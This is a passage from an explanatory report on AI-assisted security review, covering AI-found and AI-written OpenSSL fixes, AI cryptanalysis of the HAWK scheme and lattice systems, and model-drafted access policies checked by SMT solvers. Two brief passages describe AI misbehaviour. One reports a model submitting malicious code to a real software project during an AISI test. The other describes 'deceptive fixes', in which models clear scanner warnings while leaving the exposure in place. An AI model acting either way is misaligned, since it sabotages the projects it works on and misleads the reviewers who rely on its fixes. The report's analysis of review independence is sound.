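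OpenSSL credits fixes to people, so the evidence that AI wrote them is weaker than the evidence of who submitted them. Fort says that whenever OpenSSL credits a fix to an AISLE researcher, the company's system generated the patch and the maintainers accepted it with little or no change. His company sells that system, and nothing in the advisories confirms or contradicts his account.

AISLE is also the source for the flaws' ages. It dates three of January's twelve to between 1998 and 2000. OpenSSL doesn't date them, but three of the twelve affect version 1.0.2, which came out in 2015 and is the oldest version OpenSSL still checks. Whatever their exact age, many people could have found these flaws and did not.

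Fort's figures don't include false alarms. The developers of curl, a tool for transferring data, stopped offering rewards for bug reports after receiving many useless ones written by AI, according to heise online's *OpenSSL*. OpenSSL had a better experience with AISLE. Mráz, the OpenSSL Foundation's chief technical officer, praised the quality of the company's reports.

### One fix from report to release

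On January 6, 2026, AISLE reported a flaw in how OpenSSL runs one mode of the AES cipher on certain recent processors. If a program supplied data in short pieces, the library could read up to 15 bytes past the end of the data and crash. The flaw was new, since only version 3.6 had it.

AISLE's system wrote the fix, according to Fort. On March 10, 63 days after AISLE's report, Gaynor independently reported the same flaw. OpenSSL released the fix on April 7. Its advisory credits the fix to two AISLE researchers, while the public vulnerability record, as reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-28386*, also lists Gaynor as a developer. The advisory does not name a reviewer or mention any tests. Fort says that patches have to pass review by the maintainers, so that review would be the main independent check on this fix.

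That check matters because the same system diagnosed the problem and drafted the fix, so any error in the diagnosis would carry over into it. AISLE's system also reviews proposed changes to OpenSSL when a maintainer asks it to. It could therefore find a flaw, write the fix and review that fix. The maintainer would then be the only reviewer without the system's blind spots.

For all eleven fixes in the table, the people who reported the flaw also wrote or co-wrote the fix. OpenSSL credits somebody else as a co-author on four of the fixes and names only the finders on the other seven. Human researchers also often fix the flaws they find, and the person who understands a flaw best is often the right one to fix it. Adding a second author or a test by somebody else takes comparatively little effort.

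### Relatives that the fixes left behind

A correct repair can still leave a similar flaw nearby. On April 16, Gaynor reported two such flaws. In the first, two cipher modes accepted forged empty messages. Each message in these modes carries a 16-byte tag that only someone with the key should be able to compute, but OpenSSL calculated the expected tag only if there was text to decrypt. For an empty message, the expected tag stayed all zeros, so in one of the modes an attacker could forge such a message by sending a tag of zeros. In the second, the function EVP_Cipher() ignored one of its inputs when running a different mode, AES-OCB.

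OpenSSL fixed both flaws in June. In July, Billy Brumley of the Rochester Institute of Technology reported that EVP_Cipher() accepted forged empty messages in AES-OCB and one other cipher. This flaw was in the same function as one of the flaws Gaynor reported and involved the same mistake as the other. Brumley also wrote the fix, which OpenSSL released in August.

OpenSSL's April release also fixed two places where the library used an optional part of a message without checking that it was there, and the June release fixed two more. OpenSSL described the most serious flaw fixed in its January release as affecting one type of encrypted message. Two weeks later, an engineer at another company reported that it also affected a second type, and OpenSSL widened the description. The versions it told people to install stayed the same, so the original fix probably covered both types.

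Sometimes a fix is incomplete. In September, OpenSSL limited how much memory an attacker could use up through one kind of network message, but the fix did not cover messages sent twice. OpenSSL disclosed the gap in November, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenSSLに脆弱性4件 QUICなどでサービス停止のおそれ、修正版は12月1日* (2026). The report does not link the September fix to an AI model.

This shows that the AI searches were not exhaustive and that people with other methods or interests still found flaws, though it doesn't prove that a model looked at the remaining code and missed them. It is therefore worth searching for related flaws with every fix, whoever wrote it.

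### What the June policy lets people trace

In June 2026 OpenSSL adopted a policy that allows contributors to use AI tools but requires them to declare any "non-trivial" use in the commit message, the note that accompanies each change in the project's history. The declaration is a line that begins with "Assisted-by" and names the tool and the model, with its version if known. Completing a single line, reformatting and checking spelling are exempt, but contributors who are unsure whether a use counts must declare it.

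The contributor must read, understand and test the AI output before submitting it, and include appropriate tests. A person must review the content of every change before it goes in. The contributor must also sign a new version of OpenSSL's legal agreement. OpenSSL gives mainly legal reasons for the policy. The old agreement assumed that the contributor was the author and could license the copyright, which may not be true of AI output. OpenSSL also acknowledges that AI models found many of the flaws it had recently fixed.

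The declarations are still useful for security. If someone discovers that a model tends to leave out a certain check, or that an attacker has tampered with the model, the maintainers can search the history for the model's name and inspect those changes first. Once there is enough AI-assisted and unassisted code, researchers could also use the declarations to compare how often AI reviewers miss flaws in each.

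The record has several gaps:

- **Older code:** the January and April fixes came before the policy, so nobody has to label them now.
- **Individual lines:** a label covers a whole change, which may mix a person's code with a model's.
- **Reviews:** the policy covers the use of AI to create a change. A maintainer who asks a model to review one doesn't have to declare it.
- **Honesty:** the maintainers have no reliable way to detect a missing label.

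The missing record of AI reviews matters most for independence. The history could show that Claude wrote a change, but not that Claude also reviewed it and found nothing wrong. A second line naming any model that reviewed the change would fill this gap with almost no effort.

The label also doesn't protect against an author who means harm. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that a model submitted malicious code to a real software project during one of the institute's tests in July 2026. Maintainers depend on their own review and tests to stop such an author, as they always have with dishonest people.

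### A security library that a model drafted

In OpenSSL, AI mostly repairs code that people wrote. In 2025, Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, instead had Claude draft most of the code for a library, which its engineers then reviewed. The library implements OAuth, the standard that lets one app act on a user's behalf in another without learning the user's password. Cloudflare published the prompts in the project's history, which is a better record than OpenSSL's label because readers can see what an engineer asked for as well as what the model produced.

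The review missed a basic requirement. When a user approves an app, the OAuth server sends a login code to the app's web address. The server must first check that the address is registered for that app, or an attacker may be able to have the code sent somewhere else. The library did not make this check correctly. The library's lead author wrote in Cloudflare's security advisory that he had known about the requirement and thought about it a good deal, but failed to make sure the check was in the code. A second flaw let an attacker skip a safeguard that ties a login code to the app that requested it.

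Neil Madden, a security engineer outside Cloudflare, reviewed the library in *A look at CloudFlare's AI-coded OAuth library* (2025). He criticized settings that let scripts on any website call the server and found far too few tests for code this important.

As with the closed accounts in the earlier example, neither the author nor the reviewer noticed that a check was missing, in this case the address check. This time the reviewer was a person who knew the rule, so different knowledge was not enough to catch the omission. A test with an unregistered address would have caught it, no matter who wrote the code. We can't tell from one library whether models make this mistake more often than people, who have made it in many OAuth systems.

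### Old flaws removed, shared flaws suspected

AI review has helped OpenSSL. People and companies working with AI reported 29 of the 46 flaws in the four advisories, including some that had survived for more than a decade, and OpenSSL fixed them. No one knows how many flaws remain. OpenSSL fixed another 16 on December 1, including three of moderate severity, according to Linuxiac's *OpenSSL 4.1.1 Released with Fixes for 16 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). A steady flow of fixes is more likely to come from more and better searching than from the library getting worse.

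Nobody has measured whether reliance on the same few models leaves the same flaws in several libraries, so this risk is inferred. The experiments on models that review model-written code give reason to expect it, but people introduced nearly all the old flaws in OpenSSL. AI did well there at reviewing human code, which is the most favorable case for independence. As models write more of the library, AI reviewers will increasingly check model-written code.

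The advisory credits are weak evidence on whether different AI reviewers find the same flaws. Of the 25 flaws in the April and June advisories, AISLE reported seven and Gaynor eight, and both reported only one of them. If each had drawn flaws at random from the 25, they would be expected to share about two (7 × 8 / 25). The numbers are too small to distinguish one from two, and fixes can reduce the overlap, since a flaw that one team has already had fixed is no longer there for the other to find. AISLE also says that it found six flaws in curl after OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had found none. These results are encouraging, but they cover only flaws that at least one system found. A common-mode failure would come from flaws that all the systems miss, which appear in no advisory until somebody else reports them.

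Separate libraries still provide some protection. Google's BoringSSL began as a copy of OpenSSL, but April's OpenSSL flaws did not affect it, according to BoringSSL's *OpenSSL Advisory* (2026). In several cases, this was because OpenSSL's developers had introduced the flaws after the two projects split. *High-Severity Vulnerabilities Patched in OpenSSL, WolfSSL* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenSSL and another library, wolfSSL, each fixed about a dozen flaws in September, though the similar totals are not evidence that the flaws were the same.

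This protection exists because different people wrote different code. It would weaken if the three projects used the same model to add the same new feature, because the model could make the same mistake in all three. The projects could reduce the risk by using different models to write and review the feature, and by sharing tests, so that a test that catches the mistake in one library can be run on the others.

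## Post-quantum cryptography: when AI is the strongest reviewer

A patch can fix a bug in OpenSSL without changing the cipher. A flaw in a cipher's mathematics is worse because it affects every program that uses the cipher, even if the program's code is correct. Proof is little help here because nobody has proved that any cipher in common use is secure. For public-key systems, which let strangers agree on a key or verify a signature, a general proof that no fast attack exists would also settle P versus NP, the central open problem in theoretical computer science.

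People come to rely on a published cryptographic scheme after other experts have tried for years to break it and failed. Cryptographers also prove theorems about their schemes, but the theorems rest on assumptions that only failed attacks support. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) cites a 2012 paper that claimed "very strong hardness guarantees" for one family of schemes. Its proof assumed that certain problems about "ideal lattices" are hard. According to the blog, attacks on ideal lattices have been so successful that no expert would rely on that assumption today. A proof checker could confirm every step of such a proof without testing the assumption.

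AI models have recently found attacks that experts missed. As people rely more on models to search for attacks, their confidence in a cipher depends more on how well the models searched.

### Lattices and errors

Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but is meant to resist quantum ones. Future quantum computers could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the public-key methods behind most web encryption. The leading replacements use lattices, which are regular grids of points. Finding the grid point nearest to a given location is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows a practical way to do it in many hundreds of dimensions.

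Many lattice schemes hide a secret list of small numbers, *s*, in a set of equations:

*b* = *As* + *e* (mod *q*).

Everyone can see *b*, the modulus *q* and the table of numbers *A*. Without *e*, anyone could find *s* with school algebra. The list *e* adds a small random error to each equation, which makes finding *s* a lattice problem called learning with errors.

In an unstructured lattice, all the entries of *A* are random, while in a structured one, each block of *A* is generated from a single row by a fixed pattern. The pattern makes keys smaller and calculations faster, but attackers may be able to exploit it. The US standards agency NIST chose structured lattices for ML-KEM, which sets up encryption keys, and ML-DSA, which signs messages.

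### How HAWK fell

HAWK was a candidate for an additional NIST signature standard. Its designers included researchers at Leiden University, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that its Claude Mythos Preview model found in 60 hours, at a usage cost of about $100,000. The researcher who supervised the work knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices.

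Breaking HAWK means solving a problem about two descriptions of the same lattice. Earlier researchers had proved that finding a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would make the problem faster to solve. They had not determined whether HAWK's lattice had such a symmetry that an attacker could feasibly find, and Mythos found one. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, although The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's estimate for HAWK-512 fell from 2¹⁵⁰ basic computing operations to 2¹⁰⁸.

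HAWK would need keys twice as large to regain its intended security, which would remove much of its appeal. The designers withdrew it the next day, 17 hours after the attack became public by Qtonic Quantum's count. They had longer than that to decide, because Anthropic had sent them the attack in June.

The same project shows that a model can easily miss an attack. Two Claude agents considered the idea behind the HAWK attack, and one rejected it as infeasible before the other made it work. Anthropic also asked Claude to improve the best attacks on weakened versions of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. In early runs, Claude reported finding nothing "because there's nothing easy to find". After a researcher told it to look for new ideas, it found an attack on seven of the cipher's ten rounds that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The attack is still far too impractical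 to carry out and doesn't threaten full AES. But anyone who stopped after the early runs would have taken them as evidence that no better attack existed.

### The four lattice papers

On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, all with proofs in Lean. One describes a quantum attack on some structured lattices, and the other three support the security of certain lattice systems. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) cautions that a correct formal proof doesn't establish every claim in a paper or show that an attack is practical.

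The attack's running time is roughly

*n*^(poly(*k*) · log *n*),

where *n* is the size of each structured block, *k* measures how many blocks the scheme uses, and poly(*k*) is some polynomial in *k*. For a fixed *k*, this grows much more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ. Doubling *n* from 512 to 1,024 raises 2ⁿ from 2⁵¹² to 2¹⁰²⁴, but it raises *n*^(log₂ *n*) only from 2⁸¹ to 2¹⁰⁰. However, ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and gain security by increasing *k*, which makes this attack much more expensive.

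Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack needs vastly more computation than earlier ones, which were already impractical. The attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the smallest versions of the two standards. The group expects the attack to improve but advises organizations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break today's systems with far less effort.

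CIRG used AI models to help optimize the attack and estimate how much computation it needs. If the models missed a shortcut, the attack needs less computation than estimated. The margin is so large that an ordinary mistake wouldn't matter, but the Lean check of the papers doesn't cover this estimate.

On December 3, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and it urged organizations to speed up the transition. Anthropic was more cautious. According to a Reuters report quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), the company said the attack lowered its "long-term confidence" in two of the standards. These positions are compatible, since a standard can be safe today even if its long-term security is less certain.

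### Why a failed search is hard to check

One working attack is enough to show that a scheme is broken, but showing that it is secure would require ruling out every practical attack, including those nobody has thought of.

The HAWK attack was easy to confirm because anyone can generate a new HAWK-256 key and see whether the published code recovers it. Attacks that require too much computation to run take longer to check. Claude found the AES attack in about a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They had a specific argument to examine, but a reviewer has much less to examine when a model is reported to have found nothing.

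The value of such a report depends on how likely the model was to find an attack if one existed. Let *v* be the chance that a scheme has a practical attack, *d* the chance that the model finds it, and *r* the chance that its owner publishes the discovery. If no attack appears, the chance that one exists is

*v*(1 − *dr*) / (1 − *vdr*).

Suppose one scheme in five has a practical attack. If the model finds 90% of such attacks and its owner publishes all the attacks it finds, the chance that a scheme with no published attack is still breakable falls from 20% to about 2.4%. If the model finds only 10%, the chance falls only to about 18%. If the model finds 90% but its owner publishes half of those it finds, the chance is about 12%.

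The numbers are invented, but the AES runs show that *d* can depend heavily on the instructions a model receives. Anthropic and academics at three universities have built CryptanalysisBench, a collection of ciphers for testing models. Such tests can measure how many known attacks a model finds, but they can't score it on attacks that are still unknown.

CIRG asks laboratories to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Anthropic had told the group that it found no better attacks on mainstream unstructured lattices, and the group regarded this as meaningful evidence of their security. A detailed record of the search would let outsiders judge how strong that evidence is.

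### When the laboratory decides what to publish

The value of *r* began to matter in practice in December. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that each company had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in encryption now in use online. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. They consulted the US government on what to disclose and when, and are not publishing their methods.

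Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that a British official called the discovery new and valid after the US National Security Agency (NSA) briefed his or her agency. Other people have to take this on trust, and Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, objects that NIST's statement names no affected algorithms and doesn't seem to address the private discoveries. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from NSA guidance that the target may be 256-bit elliptic curves, but neither company has confirmed this. Soghoian worries that organizations will cause outages by rushing upgrades without knowing what they are defending against. He also asks, without offering evidence, whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them.

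Laboratories have good reason to withhold the methods, since publishing them would help attackers before most systems have switched. But once laboratories have shown that they will hold back some attacks, the absence of a published attack is weaker evidence that any other scheme is secure.

The companies are also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. These would stop criminals from using the models this way, but could also stop independent cryptographers, who review schemes by searching for attacks. Unless the companies make exceptions for them, more of the strongest review will happen inside a few laboratories.

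A laboratory could prove that it has a practical attack by recovering the secret key for a public challenge, without revealing how the attack works, but it has no similar way to prove that it isn't withholding one.

### Combining two schemes

CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine schemes built on different mathematics. To protect a connection, two computers agree on one key with each scheme and then mix them:

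*K* = *H*(*K*₁, *K*₂).

Here *H* is a hash function, which scrambles its inputs so that anyone missing either key can't work out *K*. For signatures, the recipient accepts a message only if both signatures are valid. In either case an attacker has to break both schemes.

How much this helps depends on who reviewed the schemes. Suppose again that one scheme in five has a practical attack, that these flaws occur independently, and that each review misses 10% of them. The table compares two separate reviewers with one model that misses the flaws in both schemes at the same time.

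| Schemes that passed review | Chance that an attacker could break the protection |
|---|---|
| One scheme | 1 in 41 |
| Two schemes, separate reviewers | 1 in 1,681 |
| Two schemes, one reviewer with fully shared blind spots | 1 in 169 |

In the last row, the model overlooks everything 10% of the time and otherwise finds every flaw. The probability that both schemes are flawed and pass review is 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004, and the probability that both pass, flawed or not, is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8² = 0.676. If both pass, the chance that both are flawed is therefore 0.004 / 0.676, or 1 in 169. The hybrid is still about four times safer than a single scheme, but separate reviewers would have made it 41 times safer.

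Two cryptographic schemes built on different mathematics can still be broken by the same attack. RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, while elliptic-curve cryptography depends on a different problem. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum method for factoring that also works, with changes, on elliptic curves. A hybrid of the two would therefore offer almost no protection against a quantum computer.

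Many web connections already combine an elliptic-curve exchange with ML-KEM. This protects them if someone finds a way to break ML-KEM with an ordinary computer, but against a quantum computer they depend on ML-KEM alone. If Valsorda is right about elliptic curves, the elliptic-curve exchange may also be weaker against ordinary computers than engineers assumed. CIRG therefore wants NIST to standardize more designs, even less efficient ones, so that engineers can combine two post-quantum schemes that don't both depend on structured lattices.

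### The case for AI review

HAWK is also the best argument for using AI as a reviewer. Experts failed to find the symmetry in two years, and Claude found it before anyone relied on the scheme. Anthropic describes this as cryptography research working as intended. Human reviewers had previously missed a flaw in SIKE, an earlier NIST candidate, until late in the process, when researchers broke it in an hour on a laptop. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, by Turing Award winner Goldwasser (2026), likewise argues that stress-testing strengthens cryptography.

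AI review may also shorten the time before people can trust a new scheme. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) was surprised by the agency's haste because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. But age is now a less reliable sign that a scheme is secure, because AI has found weaknesses in established cryptography that people had studied for years.

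This argument is convincing as long as AI review is added to human review. A model that catches some flaws that experts miss makes a scheme safer, even if it has blind spots of its own. The benefit is less certain if standards bodies cut back human review because a model found nothing, or if one model both designs a scheme and attacks it. The second case could become common if AI helps design the next generation of cryptography, as Anthropic hopes it will.

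## Access rules drafted by models and the operators who approve them

A cipher protects a file from people who don't have the key, but an access policy determines who may open it. If the policy is wrong, even strong encryption won't protect the file. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, cite leaks at Dow Jones, Verizon and elsewhere that exposed data from millions of customer accounts. The cloud systems followed their settings, but the administrators had misunderstood them.

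### A policy with a plausible error

A university course keeps its files in a cloud folder called cs240. Two rules control who can read them:

1. Allow anyone to read any file in cs240.
2. Deny students the file Answer.pdf.

The system refuses any request that no rule allows, and a deny rule overrides an allow rule. "Anyone" includes everybody on the internet, and rule 2 doesn't apply to strangers because they aren't students, so strangers can read the exam answers that students can't. Whoever wrote these rules was probably thinking only of students and teaching staff.

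The example comes from *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, in which Backes, Bolignano and colleagues introduced Amazon's policy analyzer, Zelkova, in 2018.

Firewall rules similarly control network traffic, and a small mistake in one can also have a large effect. A rule might accept connections from 11.22.33.0/24, where "/24" means that the first 24 of the address's 32 bits are fixed. The other 8 bits can vary, so the rule accepts 2⁸ = 256 addresses. If the author writes 11.22.0.0/16 instead, the rule accepts 2¹⁶ = 65,536.

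### How a solver checks a policy

Testing a policy means trying requests one at a time, and nobody can try them all. An SMT solver covers every possible request by treating the policy as a formula. Let *p* be the person who makes the request, *a* the action, *r* the file and *v* the network the request comes from. The two rules allow a request if

*a* = read ∧ *r* is in cs240 ∧ ¬(*p* = student ∧ *a* = read ∧ *r* = Answer.pdf).

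To ask whether anyone outside the university can read the answers, the analyzer adds two conditions:

*r* = Answer.pdf ∧ *v* ≠ university.

The solver then looks for values that make the whole formula true. The action has to be "read", and the file is now fixed. For that file, the part in parentheses is true of students, so *p* must be somebody else. The rules never mention *v*, so any outside network will do. The solver might return this request:

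*p* = visitor, *a* = read, *r* = Answer.pdf, *v* = home network.

Anyone can check this answer by comparing the request with the two rules.

Suppose the administrator now limits rule 1 to requests from the university's network. The formula then requires both *v* = university and *v* ≠ university, which is impossible, so the solver reports that no such request exists. This result covers every request, including ones no tester would think of. But a visitor on the campus network can still read the answers, because that visitor isn't a student either. The analyzer gives no warning about this because the question was only about other networks.

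Other errors are harder for people to see. Backes and colleagues compare two policies for a message queue that appear to accept messages only from a source called "mytopic". The policies differ in one term, and the faulty one requires only that

the message names a source ⇒ the source is mytopic.

A message that names no source meets this condition, so anyone can send one. Zelkova's built-in check for public access detects the difference. In 2018 Zelkova reported only whether a policy passed, though its developers planned to show users the offending request. The analyzer for Cedar, a newer Amazon policy language, returns the offending request.

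### How often models write the wrong rule

An early study, *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025), found that models wrote valid Amazon policies and did well on simple requests, but needed carefully structured prompts to write precise policies.

Vatsa, Hall and Eiers removed most of the ambiguity from the task. They had models explain 587 Amazon policies in English and then, in a new conversation, rebuild each policy from the explanation. An automatic comparison checked whether the original and rebuilt policies allowed the same requests. Models without a reasoning step succeeded on 15% to 46% of the policies. The paper reports a range of 86% to 94% for reasoning models in one place and 36% to 94% in another. Claude, which it describes as an outlier, probably accounts for the difference.

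The researchers also showed the reasoning models a policy and 20 requests, half of which it allowed. The models predicted the outcome correctly 59% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are a poor guide to today's error rates because the models are more than a year old and the 587 policies are variations on only 41 originals. The models' explanations of the original and the copy were very similar even when the policies differed, so an administrator who reads only the explanation could easily miss the difference.

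Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, tested a newer model, GPT-6-Luna. They gave it 200 written requirements and compared its policies with correct ones. They also tested the model inside a system called AutoCedar, which works in three steps:

1. A model breaks the requirements into single conditions, and a reviewer approves or rejects each one.
2. A fixed procedure combines the approved conditions into a target. The target has a floor *L*, the requests the policy must allow, and a ceiling *U*, the most it may allow.
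3. The model writes a policy *P*, and Cedar's analyzer checks that *L* ⊆ *P* ⊆ *U*. If the check fails, the model gets an example of a request that the policy handles wrongly and tries again.

The researchers also drew 316 access requests from requirements documents for a medical records system, a university and a conference. For these, the model had to design the policy's vocabulary as well as its rules.

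| Test with GPT-6-Luna | Model alone | AutoCedar |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that match the correct one, out of 200 | 132 (66%) | 178 (89%) |
| Requests decided correctly, out of 316 | 109 (34%) | 268 (85%) |

In the first test, AutoCedar finished 197 policies that all passed the analyzer's checks, but 19 of them were wrong. In all 19 cases the target was also wrong, and in 17 it required the policy to grant access that the correct policy refuses. The analyzer missed these errors because it compares a policy only with its target.

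The analyzer did much better when the researchers supplied the target. On 100 such tasks, GPT-5.5's first attempt met the target 84 times. The model met 94 targets with the analyzer's ordinary error messages, and all 100 when the messages also indicated whether to tighten or loosen the policy.

In one of the paper's examples of how a wrong target arises, a musician wants her band members to be able to download her new album. If the model records "band member" as a role that a user has, a member of any band can download the album. The model should instead record which band made the album and who belongs to that band. Every later check uses the vocabulary chosen at this stage, so none of them can reveal the mistake. The reviewer has to notice it, and in AutoCedar the reviewer can be another model. The researchers have not yet evaluated the system with human reviewers.

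AutoCedar also doesn't check actions that the requirements never mention, and no reviewer of the conditions would see this gap. If the model added a rule that let anyone delete tracks, the policy would still pass.

Models can be good at catching errors that researchers know to look for. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes a check in which a model translates each rule back into plain language for comparison with the original sentence. The researchers planted 120 errors in which a rule covered too much, such as all patient records instead of one field. The check found 109 of them and wrongly flagged 2.3% of 610 correct rules. Several of the 11 misses may not have been real errors. But the planted errors are artificial, and a model that misinterprets a sentence when writing a rule might repeat the mistake when checking that rule.

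### Firewalls and cloud settings

The evidence on firewall rules is thinner. *Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* (2025) reports that in earlier studies chatbots with general-purpose prompts had low success rates, and that specialized training improved them considerably. In its own design, the model fills in a structured form, and an ordinary program converts the form into firewall rules and checks them automatically. The design can also screen for dangerous patterns, such as a rule that lets any computer connect to any other. Such a screen works whoever wrote the rule, but it wouldn't detect a rule that covers a /16 address range when it should cover a /24.

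Researchers studying cloud settings have mostly counted the warnings that automatic scanners give for files written by models. Many of these files are for Terraform, a tool that sets up servers, storage and permissions from a text description. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that these counts mean little unless researchers also run the same scanner on files written by people. A high count could mean that models make more mistakes, that their files describe more equipment, or that the scanner flags almost any file. People make these mistakes too. *TerraProbe* (2026) cites a survey that found overly broad administrator permissions in 84.5% of the Terraform projects it examined.

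*TerraProbe* studies what it calls deceptive fixes, in which a model's repair removes the scanner's warning without making the system trustworthy. A scanner matches patterns, so a model can clear the warning by changing the text that matched while leaving the exposure in place. An SMT-based analyzer is harder to pass this way because it checks what the settings allow, not how they are worded.

### Who writes the question

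AI has found many software flaws by looking for crashes, but it can't find most access errors this way. *AutoCedar* points out that a memory error can be detected when the program crashes, whereas one user's ability to read another's record is an error only if somebody intended to prevent it. A person or a program therefore has to tell the analyzer what access was intended.

An organization's security staff can write their own question for Zelkova as a second policy that sets an upper limit on access. Few customers can do that well, so Amazon also writes questions for them. Rungta (2022) explains in *A billion SMT queries a day* that Amazon's storage service checks whether a customer's policy grants public access. If the solver runs out of time, the service treats the policy as public and blocks outsiders, which can lock out legitimate users but doesn't expose the file.

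A question from Amazon has the advantage of being independent of the model that wrote the customer's policy. But the question is general, and its terms have precise definitions that the customer may not know. According to *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024), a policy can count as public by allowing access from more than a set number of internet addresses. A policy that admits a smaller group of outsiders could pass this part of the check, even if the customer wanted to admit none.

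Amazon has tried two ways around this. Amazon Science's *Custom policy checks help democratize automated reasoning* describes a feature from 2023 that tests policies against a customer's own security requirements. Another feature, Access Analyzer, lists who outside an organization can reach each resource, so that a person only has to decide whether each entry is acceptable. This is easier than thinking of what to ask, such as whether a particular supplier should be able to read the payroll. The list covers only outsiders, so finding employees with too much access requires a separate check.

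The protection is weaker if the same model drafts the policy and writes the question, because it may overlook the same case, such as closed accounts, both times. An organization can avoid this by having someone else write the questions before the model drafts the policy. It can also rerun each question whenever the policy changes.

### The solver underneath

A well-chosen question doesn't help if the solver is wrong. Leonardo de Moura, who later created Lean, and Nikolaj Bjørner wrote Z3, one of the most widely used solvers, at Microsoft. At least two policy analyzers have used it. Rungta lists Z3 among Zelkova's four solvers as of 2022. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes a Z3-based system that the software company Stedi uses to check that its employees can't reach customer data.

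Zelkova runs several solvers for speed. It starts them together and accepts whichever answer arrives first, so the others don't check that answer for errors. In two million randomly chosen checks reported by Backes and colleagues, standard Z3 finished first in 96%, and Zelkova would have returned any wrong answer Z3 gave in those.

Amazon may depend less on Z3 today. University of Washington's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* reports that Access Analyzer uses another solver, cvc5, and that several products together call cvc5 about a billion times a day.

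The Z3 project has accepted changes written by Copilot, GitHub's coding agent. Its commit history (Z3, 2026) contains several from January 2026, with Copilot as the author and Bjørner, one of Z3's creators, as a co-author. These changes are to an automated workflow that checks the project's coding style, not to the code that solves formulas. They went through numbered pull requests, but the commit messages don't record who reviewed them or what the review covered. The co-author credit shows that Bjørner was involved, but not that anyone else looked at the changes.

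A later commit by Bjørner lists other Z3 workflows that run on Copilot. One is named "code-simplifier", which suggests that Copilot may also propose changes to the solver's own code, but the commit doesn't show whether the project accepted any. Z3's documentation also describes a Copilot agent that runs standard bug-finding tools on the solver. Those tools follow fixed rules, so their findings don't depend on Copilot's judgment, but someone still has to read what the agent reports.

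Copilot also wrote a daily test of the solver. According to Z3's history, the test builds the latest version of Z3 and uses it to build F*, a verification language that relies on Z3. If a change makes Z3 unable to prove something it used to prove, the build should fail. But the test is much weaker against the more dangerous kind of bug, where Z3 wrongly reports that no counterexample exists. F* would then accept more proofs, and the build would still succeed.

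The same bug could make Zelkova report that no outsider can read a file when one can. Researchers have also used F* to verify encryption code, so a single flaw in Z3 could in principle undermine both a cryptographic library's proof and the check on an access policy. That would be a common-mode failure of two defenses that seem unrelated. Z3's records contain no evidence that an AI-written change has caused such a bug, and people have introduced solver bugs without AI help.

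As Tegmark and Omohundro proposed, the solver could supply a proof for a separate program to check. Only its "no" answers need one, because a "yes" already comes with a request that anyone can test. In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had a coding agent write an entire solver that produces Lean proofs for its "no" answers. So far it handles only a simple class of formulas, without the text patterns that access policies need. Producing and checking proofs would also lengthen the wait for Zelkova's customers, who need its answer whenever they change a policy on their storage.

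### How Amazon tests Cedar

A program can enforce a correct policy incorrectly. To guard against this, Amazon built two versions of Cedar. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, says its engineers write a readable model of each core component in Lean and prove key properties of it. They write the production code separately in Rust, then run both on millions of random inputs and compare the results. According to the Lean project, the model is about a tenth of the size of the production code, so people can realistically read it.

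If a coding agent rewrote the Rust code, the Lean model and its proofs would still be there to test it against. Cedar's check therefore depends much less on the code's author than Z3's visible record of review does. However, the proofs apply to the Lean model, and only testing connects that model to the Rust code. If a flaw affected one random input in a billion, ten million tests would have about a 1% chance of finding it, while someone who planted the flaw would know exactly which request to send.

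The comparison would also miss a misunderstanding that both versions share. Only the proofs could reveal it, and only if it violated a property the engineers chose to prove.

Amazon has proved in Lean that Cedar's analyzer correctly translates policies into formulas. The analyzer still sends those formulas to a solver, such as cvc5.

### What people catch when they read a policy

The last check on an access rule is often the person who approves it. *Automating Conflict-Aware ACL Configurations with Natural Language Intents* (2025) describes Xumi, a system in which a model interprets a network operator's request and the operator approves or corrects the result. An operator who corrects it is expected to explain what is wrong and how to find the right answer. This is sensible as long as the operator can spot the error.

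Vatsa, Hall and Eiers tested how well people review access policies. They gave two cases to 41 software engineers and graduate students with moderate experience of Amazon's cloud. In one, a policy contained several narrow rules and one broad rule that exposed every storage folder. In the other, someone had rewritten a policy without changing what it allowed. Participants first read the policies as text, then used a tool that summarizes what a policy permits.

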